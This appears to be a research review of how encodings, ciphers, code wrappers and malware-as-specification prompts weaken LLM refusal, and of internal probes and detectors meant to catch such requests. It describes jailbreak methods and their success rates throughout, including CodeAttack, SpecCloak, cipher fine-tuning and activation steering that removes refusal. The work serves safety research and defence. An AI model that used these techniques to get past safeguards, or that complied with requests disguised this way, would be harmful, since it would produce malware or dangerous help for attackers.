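In Qwen, the characters caused the whole loss, and the template alone made almost no difference. In Tülu, most of the loss came from the template. In Mistral, the two effects partly cancelled out.

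The subtraction only roughly separates the effect of the template from that of the encoded characters. In the template-only condition, the prompt describes a readable request as encoded, and a model might react to that contradiction as well as to the mention of an encoding. Zhang and colleagues also did not test encoded requests without the template, so they could not check whether the characters alone would have the same effect. Still, a researcher who compared only plain and encoded requests would have attributed the change to a failure of Llama's early layers to process odd characters, when most of it came from the template's sentence in ordinary English.

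### A second encoding, with different results

Zhang and colleagues tried seven encodings in all. Most were unusable, either because the models could not read them or because too many replies just repeated the encoded text. None of the four models could read Base64. The only other encoding that worked for more than one model uses Unicode's mathematical bold letters.

| Model | Harmful refused | Benign refused | Harm gap |
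|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined |

Mistral could not decode any of the bold text and did not engage with any request, so its harm gap does not measure harm detection. The other three models read the bold letters perfectly, so poor comprehension cannot explain their results. With homoglyphs, these three still refused nearly all harmful requests but also refused many harmless ones. With bold letters, they refused fewer requests of both kinds, and Llama and Tülu stopped refusing a large share of the harmful ones. The bold-letter results are much closer to what mismatched generalization predicts.

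Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss depends on the combination of model and encoding, but they do not know why the two encodings differ. The difference is hard to interpret partly because each encoding has its own template, so the announcement changes along with the characters. They report the template-only condition just for homoglyphs.

The results for bold letters also weaken one of their broader claims, that harmful requests alone can barely separate models in encoded text. The three models that could read bold letters refused harmful requests at rates from 0.44 to 0.86. But ranking the models by these rates gives the wrong order. Llama refused more harmful requests than Tülu, yet its harm gap was less than half as large.

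### How far post-training helped

Tülu 3's developers released the model after each of three training stages, so researchers can track how the harm gap changes during training. The first stage trains the model to imitate example answers, the second trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Zhang and colleagues repeated the homoglyph test after each stage.

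| After | Gap, plain | Gap, encoded | Difference | Share of plain gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 36% |
| Preferred answers | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 58% |

From the first stage to the last, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and benign requests grew by 0.25 in plain text and 0.26 in encoded text (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38). Nearly all the improvement came from fewer refusals of benign requests, whose refusal rate fell from 79% to 48% in encoded text. The refusal rate for harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, so a benchmark with only harmful requests would have shown no improvement or a slight decline.

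The encoded gap rose from 36% to 58% of the plain one, although the absolute difference between plain and encoded text did not shrink, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise. All of that proportional rise came in the last stage, and it is unclear why reinforcement learning on checkable tasks would help most with encoded text. The rise in that stage, 0.17, is only just above the 0.15 that they regard as detectable with 100 prompts.

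### A probe that recognised its own prompts

These refusal rates don't show what happens inside the model. The encoding may damage the harm signal, or the signal may survive but no longer trigger refusal.

Zhang and colleagues later withdrew their apparent evidence that the harm signal survives encoding intact, because they had trained and tested their probe on the same 200 requests. They had trained it on the activations for the harmful and benign requests in plain text, then applied it to the encoded versions, where it separated harmful from benign almost perfectly in all four models.

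Changing the encoding does not fix that, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 200 prompts and trains a probe to separate heads from tails. An activation in a model of this size has several thousand entries, so some combination of them will almost certainly separate the two groups. The researcher then encodes the same prompts. If the model decodes them well, each encoded prompt produces an activation close to that of its original, so the probe again separates heads from tails. It then appears to detect a property that survives encoding, even though the labels were random.

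Frank (2026) reports in *How Alignment Routes* that probes for politically sensitive prompts could reach 100% accuracy, but so could probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. When tested on a topic absent from training, the probes trained on the correct labels kept 91 to 100% accuracy, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

Zhang and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.81 on encoded versions of requests it had not seen, lower than the same kind of probe achieved on unseen requests in plain text. Its AUC was 0.19 to 0.38 higher when it had seen the requests before. Some of the remaining signal may reflect length rather than harm, because the harmful requests were longer and length alone gave an AUC of 0.65. The lower scores suggest that encoding degrades the harm signal, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim this, since they had only 100 requests of each kind and did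 not intervene on the activations.

Two standard checks had missed the mistake: comparing the probe with one trained on shuffled labels, and comparing its score with scores on encodings that the model could not read. The second check failed because an unreadable prompt does not produce an activation close to that of its original, so the comparison score stays low whether or not the probe has memorised anything.

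### Probes before and after a model learns a cipher

Training can change a model's ability to read a cipher while the probe stays the same. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) used this in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* to test whether a harm signal returns once a model understands the text.

Researchers trained four kinds of probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B to detect requests related to biological weapons in plain-text conversations. One probe reached an AUC of 99.9% on plain text. The researchers then tested the probes on conversations in five ciphers, which substituted letters, rearranged them or turned them into numbers. The AUC fell to between 57% and 67%, little better than guessing. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations in each cipher and explanations of how the cipher worked. Without retraining, the same probes reached 96 to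 99% on the ciphers.

On its face, this is strong evidence that harm detection can be independent of surface form once the model can read the input. It also fits the idea that a detector inside the model can use whatever the model has already decoded. However, the probes combined attention outputs from every layer, so the result doesn't show at what depth the signal returned.

The jump from 60% to 98% doesn't rule out the possibility that these probes also recognised individual prompts, because memorisation could produce the same jump. Before fine-tuning, the model couldn't read the ciphers, so the encoded prompts would have looked nothing like the originals to the probe, and a probe that had memorised the originals would have failed. After fine-tuning, the encoded prompts would have resembled the originals, and the same probe would have scored highly.

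The probes' results are less reliable if the probes saw the test conversations during training. He and colleagues describe separate training and test sets, so this is much less of a concern for their result than for Zhang and colleagues'. They do not name the dataset they encoded, but it was probably the one that combines 7,000 attack conversations with 11,000 harmless chats from WildChat, a public collection, because the plain-text scores closely match. However, the attack conversations in training and testing come from the same line of research, and He and colleagues do not report checking for near-duplicates.

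A more serious doubt is whether the probes learned to detect harm. If the harmful examples are attacks involving biology and the harmless ones are everyday chats, a probe can separate them by topic or style. A model that can read a cipher can recover the text's topic and style as well as its harmfulness, so a probe could still separate the enciphered examples without detecting harm.

A probe's accuracy on prompts from its training datasets can be misleading. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes, mainly on last-layer activations, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on unseen prompts from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful sets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

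Wang and colleagues then rewrote the harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their sentence structure. The probes for Llama-3.1-8B still flagged about 79% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts. When the researchers reworded those harmless prompts so that they no longer resembled the originals, the false alarm rate fell to 4%. The probes had relied heavily on how people phrase harmful requests.

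He and colleagues designed their probes to avoid one version of this problem. Their main probe averages its scores over short stretches of text and flags harm only when several stretches point towards it, so that a single alarming word doesn't trigger it. After training only on English conversations, it reached an AUC of 99.7% on non-English ones, so it does not simply recognise English words.

But topic still seems to matter. He and colleagues also report a stricter score, which covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. For Llama, this score was 96% on the set with everyday chats and 68% on a set where the harmful and harmless conversations were both about biology. All the probes also did worse on harmless prompts that mentioned dangerous pathogens, such as crossword clues. Encoding the biology conversations would show how much of the recovered signal concerns harm.

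### Ciphers that the probe has never seen

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) avoids the problem of repeated prompts more explicitly. It considers attackers who use a company's fine-tuning service to teach a model a cipher and train it to answer harmful questions in that cipher. The researchers did this to Llama-3.1-70B with several ciphers. They trained a probe on the last input token at layer 32 of 80 (40% depth), then tested it on new prompts in ciphers the probe had not seen. The probe flagged 96.8 to 99.5% of these prompts as harmful.

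Every test prompt in a cipher was harmful, and the harmless prompts went to other versions of the model, which had received ordinary fine-tuning. A probe that flagged anything in cipher would therefore have scored just as well. Zhang and colleagues identified the same problem in tests of refusal. The conversations encoded by He and colleagues appear to have included both harmful and harmless ones, so their probes could not succeed this way.

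This may also explain why the two groups disagree about probes trained only on plain text. He and colleagues found that such probes transferred almost perfectly. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, they did poorly, but adding a single family of ciphers to the training data improved them dramatically. That improvement would be expected if the new examples taught the probe to recognise ciphers or the fine-tuning that went with them. Another possible explanation is a badly placed cut-off, because the second group measured accuracy, which, unlike AUC, depends on the cut-off.

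The same researchers found about a hundred directions, each computed after removing the previous ones, that separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. They conclude that the model represents harm in many dimensions, but prompts that differ in encoding and fine-tuning as well as harm would also differ along many directions.

### A refusal circuit that misses the signal

Frank looked for the point in the network where a cipher interferes with refusal. He first traced how three small models go from detecting sensitive content to refusing. In each, he identified one attention head that acts as a gate and several later heads that strengthen the refusal signal. The gate is at or a little before the halfway point: layer 17 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, 13 of 32 in Phi-4-mini and 13 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B.

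Frank disabled the gate to test whether the later heads depend on it. This weakened the contribution of five of the six later heads he tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. In a small control on Qwen, disabling the gate reduced the later contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten randomly chosen heads at similar depths. The gate does not control refusal by itself. Phi still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests with its gate disabled, and refusals fell to 8 of 33 only when Frank intervened on ten heads across several layers.

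For the cipher test, Frank taught each model a letter-substitution cipher through examples in the prompt. He used 120 sensitive prompts, each matched with a harmless one of similar structure. The sensitive prompts were harmful requests for Phi and Gemma, and questions about Chinese politics for Qwen.

He then measured each encoded prompt along the direction that separates sensitive prompts from their matches in plain text. The score fell by 88% in Phi at layer 16 (50% depth) and by 70% in Gemma at layer 14 (54%). Frank also reports a 66% drop in Qwen, but at layer 35, next to the output. The evidence for a weaker signal at Qwen's gate is a pilot with only eight prompts, in which the encoded sensitive prompts scored slightly lower there than harmless ones in plain text.

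A second measurement tested whether the gate's activation still affected the signal associated with refusal later in the network. In plain text, replacing the activation with the one from the matched prompt changed that signal. With encoded prompts, this effect shrank by about 99% in Phi and Gemma and 70% in Qwen. The models mostly responded to encoded prompts by trying to decode the text or solve it as a puzzle.

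Frank next copied the gate's activation from the plain-text version of each request into the encoded run. In Phi, refusals rose from 0 to 58 out of 120. This is good evidence that the rest of the circuit still works and that the cipher stops the gate from triggering it, though an automatic rule counted the refusals and nobody checked them by hand. In Qwen, the same intervention restored no refusals, even with ten heads, but there was little to restore, since Qwen refused only 9 of the 120 political questions in plain text by the same rule.

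In Phi, the signal in encoded prompts rose again at layers 24 to 29 (75 to 91% depth), well after the gate. Perhaps the model decodes the request too late to affect the gate. If so, safety training that acts only at an early or middle depth would miss requests that take longer to decode. Frank suggests adding detectors at several depths, but he has not tested this defence. He also warns that the late rise may come from processing a cipher, and a harmless prompt in cipher might show it too, because the comparison was with harmless prompts in plain text.

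The weak signal at the gate may have an even simpler explanation. Results from He and colleagues suggest that these small models could barely read the cipher. Frank tested one cipher in depth, and his experiments do not show whether the models failed to read a request or read it but failed to detect the harm in it. Fine-tuning Phi to read the cipher and measuring the gate again would help to answer this.

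### Ciphers near low-resource languages

Models may process ciphers somewhat like languages they barely know. Gross, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, averaged the internal representations of 45 prompts in each of 16 natural languages and 10 ciphers. In two Llama models, the ciphers clustered together, close to Amharic and two Arctic languages, Inupiaq and Kalaallisut, and away from languages such as German, French and Spanish.

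Gross and colleagues also computed the difference between text in one letter cipher and its English original, and added this direction to Llama-3.1-8B at layers 7 to 14 (22 to 44% depth). The model sometimes answered in the cipher, but it also produced Welsh, Swahili, Somali and other languages that it does not officially support. Similar steering of Qwen and Gemma had little effect until it was strong enough to produce mostly random text.

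The results from Gross and colleagues suggest that ciphers and low-resource languages share some internal structure. Alternatively, Llama may represent many kinds of unfamiliar text alike because it understands them poorly. That poor understanding would then help explain why harm detection fails in Yoruba and Zulu as well as in ciphers. Gross and colleagues did not test harmful prompts, so this link remains speculative.

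When a model does know a cipher, it seems to convert the text close to the output. In one example, Llama was writing a word in a simple code that replaces some letters with digits. The logit lens showed the plain English word at around layers 22 to 24 (69 to 75% depth), and the coded characters emerged only in the last two of its 32 layers. The English word also appeared first when Llama-2 translated into Chinese.

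The small models succeeded at few such tasks. Llama-3.1-8B failed every attempt to convert single words into seven of the ten ciphers, while GPT-5 got at least 29 of 30 right in all of them. When a model as capable as GPT-5 fails to refuse, an inability to handle common ciphers is no longer a likely reason.

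## Harmful requests expressed as code

Chat models read code much better than they read most ciphers, because their training text contains so much code. If a model fails to refuse a harmful request written as code, it is therefore less likely that the model couldn't read the request.

A harmful request can be written as code, or it can ask for harmful code. In the first case, someone takes a question that could be asked in plain English, such as how to commit fraud, and builds a program around it so that the model answers while completing the program. In the second, the user wants a harmful program, such as ransomware, and may ask for it in plain English. Results on one kind of request are weak evidence about the other because the causes of failure can differ. A model could fail on the first because it does not recognize a harmful question written as code, and on the second because it has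 learned to write whatever software a user describes.

### Code as a wrapper

In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) turned the 520 AdvBench requests into incomplete Python programs and gave them to eight models. They tested three versions. One kept each request as a whole sentence, and the other two split it into words, which were harder to reassemble in one version than in the other. The table gives the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4.

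| Model | Whole sentence | Separate words | Separate words, harder to reassemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama-2-70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |

The average attack success rate rose from 51% to 68% and then 78%, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that refusal weakens as the input moves away from natural language. That explanation fits GPT-4 and Claude 2 well. GPT-3.5, Claude Instant and CodeLlama already failed to refuse requests given as whole sentences, and the attack's success rates on them fell slightly in the hardest version. Smaller models often could not reassemble the request and took its first word to be the whole task. The paper's claim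 of success above 80% on every model relies on choosing the most successful version of the attack for each model.

Ren and colleagues suggest that training on code gives models a bias towards completing programs that outweighs safety. To test this, they put unrelated, harmless code in front of the wrapped requests. The success rate rose from 32% to 42% for GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% for Claude 2. The same code in front of plain requests had no effect, so the presence of code alone does not stop these models from refusing.

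Newer commercial models resist CodeAttack much better. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, measured success rates of 0.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.3% for GPT-5.2, 7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11% for Grok 4.1. They counted only responses with the highest harmfulness score, which lowers the rates. CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request before wrapping it in code, still succeeded 12 to 71% of the time. CodeAttack had been public since March 2024, so developers may have trained their models against it without solving the general problem.

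Attack success still varies widely among small and older models. In *BreakFun* (2025), the three versions of CodeAttack succeeded 8 to 9% of the time on GPT-OSS 20B, 28 to 68% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 to 77% on GPT-4.1 Mini. Chua and colleagues measured success rates of 35% on Llama-3.1-8B and 69% on the 70-billion-parameter version, which probably understands the wrapped requests better.

### Code as the product

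*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public collections of prompts that ask for malicious code. It also cites Young and Moody's own unpublished benchmark, in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests to explain something harmful but fewer of the matching requests for a program. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. One example contrasts writing a keylogger, which secretly records typing, with explaining how one works. Textbooks already contain the explanation, while a working keylogger can do damage at once, so these models seem to refuse the less dangerous request more often.

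Some of the thirteen collections mix requests for harmful explanations with requests for harmful programs, which can distort comparisons. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for explanations and 40% of requests for programs. It would refuse 89.5% of a collection that is nine-tenths explanations and 45.5% of one that is nine-tenths programs. The collections also range from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and none includes a standard measure of annotator agreement on what counts as a refusal.

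Whether a model refuses a request for a harmful program also depends heavily on the wording. *Breaking the Code* (2025) tested coding agents (models that can edit and run files). Removing explicitly malicious words from the prompts raised the attack success rate from 15% to 49% for GPT-4.1 and from 19% to 65% for o1.

In *SpecCloak*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of explicit risk words with the effect of a request's form. They gave five open models 104 requests for malware, written either in plain language or as engineering specifications, with and without those words.

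| Refusal rate | Plain, risk words kept | Plain, risk words removed | Specification, risk words kept | Specification, risk words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 55% | 9% | 7% |

Removing the words cut refusal by 33 to 63 percentage points, but rewriting the request as a specification nearly eliminated refusal, even when the words remained. All the requests were for programs, so asking for a program cannot by itself explain the drop. The models refused none of the benign requests in either form, so the difference in refusal rates between harmful and benign requests fell from 74–100 points to 0–9.

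The specifications changed several things at once, including the role given to the model, the technical detail and the output instructions. Models that did not refuse did not always produce working malware. Of Mistral's 104 responses to specifications without risk words, 53 were degenerate text.

### Why code is a harder test than translation

A translated request is still worded as a request, and its meaning is in a few neighbouring words. When a request is written as a program, the model may have to work out its meaning in several steps. Suppose a program sets a to 3, b to a + 2 and c to 2 × b. Then c is 10, a number that appears nowhere in the text. The model has to compute b before c, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A probe placed after the model computes b but before it computes c could find the 5 but not the 10.

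A harmful request scattered across a program raises the same difficulty, because the model may assemble it only in the late layers, after the depth at which harm detection normally triggers refusal. Frank's results on ciphers in Phi, where the signal rose again well after the gate, would fit such a delay. If assembling the request takes more layers than the network has, its meaning may emerge only as the model writes, since each new token gives the model another pass through all the layers.

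A program may contain a harmful sentence for a good reason. A developer testing a content filter needs harmful examples, for instance, so the model has to judge both what the sentence means and what the program does with it. Translating a request into another language doesn't add this ambiguity. When the prompt is a program, the expected response is also more code, so a refusal in English would break the format.

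### Harm signals in wrapped requests

Chua and colleagues provide the main internal measurements of code-wrapped requests. They measured CodeAttack prompts that had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B along the harm axis at the last token of the instruction. Ordinary harmful prompts scored high between layers 12 and 28 (38 to 88% depth). The CodeAttack prompts stayed near zero at every layer, close to benign prompts, and also scored low along the refusal direction. Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

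This suggests that the model fails to detect the harm while it reads the prompt. The harm signal rose to a moderate level once Llama was writing its answer, mostly in layers 8 to 28, so the model may partly detect the harm at that stage. The paper is inconsistent on this point, because it later describes CodeAttack as looking benign during the response as well.

A score near zero does not prove that the model failed to detect the harm, because wrapping requests in a program may shift the scores of harmful and harmless requests alike. Chua and colleagues computed the harm axis from plain English prompts and did not measure harmless requests wrapped in the same programs. If those harmless requests scored well below zero, the model would still be separating them from harmful ones.

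These probes also read the prompt at a single token, which may be far from the request. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested such probes on three models, using jailbreaks that surround a request with role-play or other text. The probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests but only 64 to 87% of the jailbreaks. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts, and in all of them the probe detected harm at the request's own tokens.

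That result is weaker than it sounds, because the probes also fired somewhere in every harmless prompt. Doda then modelled how activations changed over the whole prompt, which caught 90 to 94% of the missed jailbreaks and flagged 6 to 15% of the harmless prompts. But none of the harmless prompts had a jailbreak wrapper, so the method may have recognised the wrappers rather than the harm. When a program splits a request into separate words, a probe may also be unable to find the request at any single place in the prompt.

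Training results indirectly support the view that models fail to detect harm in wrapped requests. If a model detected the harm but did not act on it, tying the harm signal more closely to refusal should help. Chua and colleagues trained models to strengthen this link, using plain harmful requests, and compared the results with ordinary training on examples of refusals. The rewording attack in the table rewrites a request until the model answers.

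| Attack success rate | Original model | Trained on refusals | Trained to tie harm to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewording | 47% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CodeAttack | 35% | 46% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rewording | 75% | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CodeAttack | 42% | 51% | 34% |

Both methods worked well against rewording. Neither did much against CodeAttack, which succeeded more often after ordinary refusal training. But in the larger Llama, tying harm to refusal cut CodeAttack's success rate from 69% to 24%. The larger model may detect more of the harm in requests expressed as code, although Chua and colleagues do not report its harm scores on them.

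### A possible task mode for code

For harmful programs, the evidence somewhat favours a task mode, an internal state that prepares the model to write code and competes with refusal. To look for this state, Chen and colleagues computed a code-output direction from separate, harmless programming tasks. This direction is the average difference in activations between prompts that ask for code and prompts that ask for an explanation or review of code, measured at the last prompt token after the final layer. Rewriting malware requests as specifications raised their cosine similarity with this direction in all five models, by 0.12 to 0.51.

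In a control with harmless tasks, telling the model to output only code raised the score by 0.17 to 0.49, while changing the layout barely changed it. The specifications contained such an instruction, so it may account for much of the rise. Because the score is measured right before the first word of the answer, it may show only that the model is about to write code, not that this state suppressed refusal.

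Chen and colleagues got more direct but still ambiguous evidence from an intervention. They calculated the average difference in activations between the specifications and the plain requests, then added it at 78 to 86% depth while the models responded to plain requests. The models stopped refusing all 293 requests they had previously refused, and their new responses usually contained code. But the models had mostly answered the specifications and mostly refused the plain requests, so adding the difference may simply subtract refusal.

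To check this, Chen and colleagues removed the part of the code-output direction that lay along the difference between harmful and benign plain requests. The remaining vector still stopped at least 97% of refusals in three models, but only 33% in Llama-3 and none in Llama-2. Random vectors of the same length stopped two-thirds of refusals in Qwen3, though often by making the model produce degenerate text. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that the code-output direction causes the drop in refusal, and they did not measure harm detection separately.

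Tool calls are a close parallel, because the model again produces structured output that triggers an action. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched requests in ordinary chat and with tools available, such as one for placing trades. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10 to 52% led to an unsafe tool call. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt lowered that rate in every model, including from 25% to 3% in Gemma. The models could therefore recognise in many cases that they should not act.

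The difference-in-means direction between harmful and benign chat prompts mixes harm detection with refusal. Activation along it fell in four of the five models when tools were available, and lower activation predicted unsafe calls (AUC 0.76 to 0.86). Restoring activation to its chat level 81 to 84% of the way through the layers prevented 13 to 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Of the calls that remained, 80 to 96% were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether the model acts more than how safely it acts. The prompts with tools were also worded differently, so the tools may not have caused the whole drop in activation.

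### What each explanation predicts

No experiment has yet followed harm detection and refusal separately through the layers for matched harmful and harmless requests in code. Such a test could distinguish four explanations, which predict different scores:

| Explanation | Harm score, harmful minus harmless | Refusal score | Change that should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost detection | Near zero at every layer and token | Low throughout | Adding the harm signal in the middle layers |
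| Late detection | Near zero in the middle, higher in late layers or during the answer | Low, or rises too late | Adding the harm signal earlier |
| Detection without refusal | High from the middle layers on, as in plain English | Low throughout | Adding the refusal direction |
| Competing task mode | High from the middle layers on | Rises, then falls as the code-output signal grows | Weakening the code-output signal |

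The CodeAttack results on small models best fit the explanation that the model fails to detect harm or detects it late. The tool-call results better fit two other explanations, that the model detects harm but does not refuse, or that a competing task mode is involved. The data on specifications cannot distinguish these two explanations from a failure to detect harm.

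## A harm detector built on the layers that languages, images and speech share

A separate detector can flag a harmful request that the model itself would not refuse. Most detectors are language models that read the request as text and label it safe or unsafe, so they have to understand every language, encoding and format a request might use. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) instead built a detector from the activations of the model it protects. They looked for the layer where the activations for a sentence and its translation are most similar, relative to those for unrelated sentences. They trained a small harm classifier on that layer, hoping that what it learned in some languages would carry over to others.

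### Scoring a layer

To score a layer, Verma and colleagues took N English sentences (e) and their translations (l), averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, and measured the cosine similarity between sentences. The U-Score is

U-Score = (1 / N) Σ cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − (1 / N(N − 1)) Σ cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), where i ≠ j in the second sum

The first term is the average similarity between a sentence and its translation. The second is the average similarity between a sentence and the translations of other sentences. Wu and colleagues had used the same kind of subtraction.

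Suppose three English sentences and their Swahili translations have these invented similarities at one layer:

| | Translation 1 | Translation 2 | Translation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The three true pairs average (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.80. The six mismatched pairs average 1.80 / 6 = 0.30, so the U-Score is 0.80 - 0.30 = 0.50. At another layer, every true pair might score 0.95 and every mismatched pair 0.90. Translations are closer together there, but so are the mismatched pairs, and the U-Score is only 0.05.

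The researchers applied the same formula to images paired with captions and to speech recordings paired with transcripts. In each model, they chose the layer with the highest score.

| Model | Pairs compared | Chosen layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Sentences and translations | 57 of 81 | 70% |
| Molmo-7B | Images and captions | 22 of 28 | 79% |
| LLaMA-Omni 8B | Speech and transcripts | 21 of 32 | 66% |

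All three layers lie well past the midpoint. Molmo wrote the captions for its own images, which may have raised the similarity between image and caption. The text comparison covered 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers or other encodings. Ciphers had much lower U-Scores than natural languages, so Llama often fails to match an enciphered sentence to the original.

### Training and accuracy

Verma and colleagues trained the text detector using 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, from Aegis, a dataset of prompts labelled for safety. They translated these into the other 72 languages and ciphers, then trained a small neural network on Llama's activations for 37 of the 73 (29 natural languages and 8 ciphers), without changing Llama itself. The detector's accuracy was 86.22% in natural languages and 73.06% in ciphers. Similar detectors reached 88.31% on images and 93.09% on speech.

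Each detector was trained on the kind of input it was tested on, and each used a different model, so the image and speech results do not show that harm detection carries over from text. Testing a text-trained detector on images would show whether what it learned transfers through the shared layer, but the researchers did not try this.

The main figures for text are also hard to interpret, because most of the test sets contain only harmful prompts, and a detector that flags every prompt would score 100% on those sets. The table shows average accuracy on seven English test sets translated into all 73 languages and ciphers. PolyGuard and AegisGuard are text-based detectors with about 7 billion parameters, and the last row is calculated from the mix of prompts.

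| Accuracy | Five harmful-only sets | Two mixed sets | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGUARD | 88% | 76% | 85% |
| AegisGuard, stricter version | 84% | 70% | 80% |
| PolyGuard | 62% | 77% | 66% |
| Flagging every prompt | 100% | 51% | 86% |

Flagging every prompt would score slightly higher overall than OMNIGUARD. OMNIGUARD does separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, since it scores 76% on the sets that mix the two, where flagging everything would score about 51%. But PolyGuard does slightly better on those sets, and it also leads on the two other mixed sets, one in Ukrainian and one in Thai. OMNIGUARD's large lead over PolyGuard therefore comes from catching more harmful prompts, and may partly reflect a lower threshold for flagging.

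The breakdown by language has the same problem. PolyGuard did better than OMNIGUARD in high-resource languages (94% against 88%) and worse in low-resource ones (79% against 86%). On ciphers, PolyGuard scored 21%, but the stricter AegisGuard scored 83%, ten points above OMNIGUARD. That is close to what AegisGuard would get by flagging all enciphered text, so it may be reacting to the cipher rather than the request.

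For a fairer comparison, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned PolyGuard on the 37 languages and ciphers that OMNIGUARD had seen and tested both on the other 36. OMNIGUARD averaged 82% and PolyGuard 75%, though PolyGuard was again about a point ahead on the mixed sets. Some of the unseen languages and ciphers were very similar to ones in the training data. The detectors had been trained on Bosnian, for example, which is very close to the unseen Croatian and Serbian, and many of the unseen ciphers shifted the alphabet just as the training ones did, but by a different number of letters. Zulu, Amharic and Lao are harder tests, but the paper does not report their scores separately.

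OMNIGUARD's image detector caught 95% of harmful requests that combined a picture with a question. VLMGuard, another detector trained on the same images, caught 89%. When the request appeared as text inside the picture, OMNIGUARD caught all the rotated or mirrored requests but only 0.4% of those in Base64, presumably because Molmo had not decoded their meaning. The image tests appear to have contained only harmful requests, so they don't measure false alarms.

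OMNIGUARD was at least 90% accurate on eight of the nine speech test sets. On the ninth, which includes harmless comments, it was 82% accurate, compared with 93% for the text detector on the English originals. The text detector used a much larger model, so speech may not explain the whole gap.

The detector failed on code when it was trained only on English text. Verma and colleagues put AdvBench requests and an equal number of harmless comments into the three program formats from CodeAttack, and the detector was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Fewer than five examples in the new format raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. But the harmful prompts were instructions and the harmless ones were online comments, so the examples may have taught it to tell instructions from comments rather than harmful prompts from harmless ones. Some text detectors reached 90% without any examples,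 but Verma and colleagues left them out of the comparison because they thought the detectors' training data probably included such attacks.

The failure on code fits the measurements by Chua and colleagues, who found almost no harm signal in successful CodeAttack prompts while Llama was processing them. A layer that represents translations of a sentence similarly does not necessarily do the same for a sentence and a program that contains it.

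### What the choice of layer contributes

Verma and colleagues trained detectors on four layers of Llama and tested them on four mixed sets of toxic and harmless text. Average accuracy was 64% at layer 10 (12% depth), 73% at layer 57 (70%), 68% at layer 75 (93%) and 59% at the last layer, so the choice of layer clearly matters. But the nearest layers they tried on either side of layer 57, the U-Score's choice, were 18 and 47 layers away. The comparison therefore cannot show that the U-Score finds the best layer, or that it works better than trying each layer on validation data. They did not repeat the comparison for harmful-only sets, ciphers, images or speech.

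The comparison of layers also does not explain why OMNIGUARD beat other detectors. OMNIGUARD reads a 70-billion-parameter model, while the text detectors have 1 to 13 billion parameters and most were not trained on ciphers. Fine-tuning PolyGuard removed part of the difference in training but not the difference in size.

Because the training data included 37 languages and ciphers, the classifier could have learned to recognize harm in each one separately. A better test of the shared layer would train the classifier in English alone, at many depths, and test it in other languages. If the shared layer is what makes harm detection carry over between languages, accuracy should drop least outside English when the classifier is trained at that layer.

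### Probes that learn phrasing

The probes that Wang and colleagues tested in *False Sense of Security* seemed to detect wording rather than harm. They missed most harmful prompts from datasets they weren't trained on and flagged harmless rewrites of harmful prompts.

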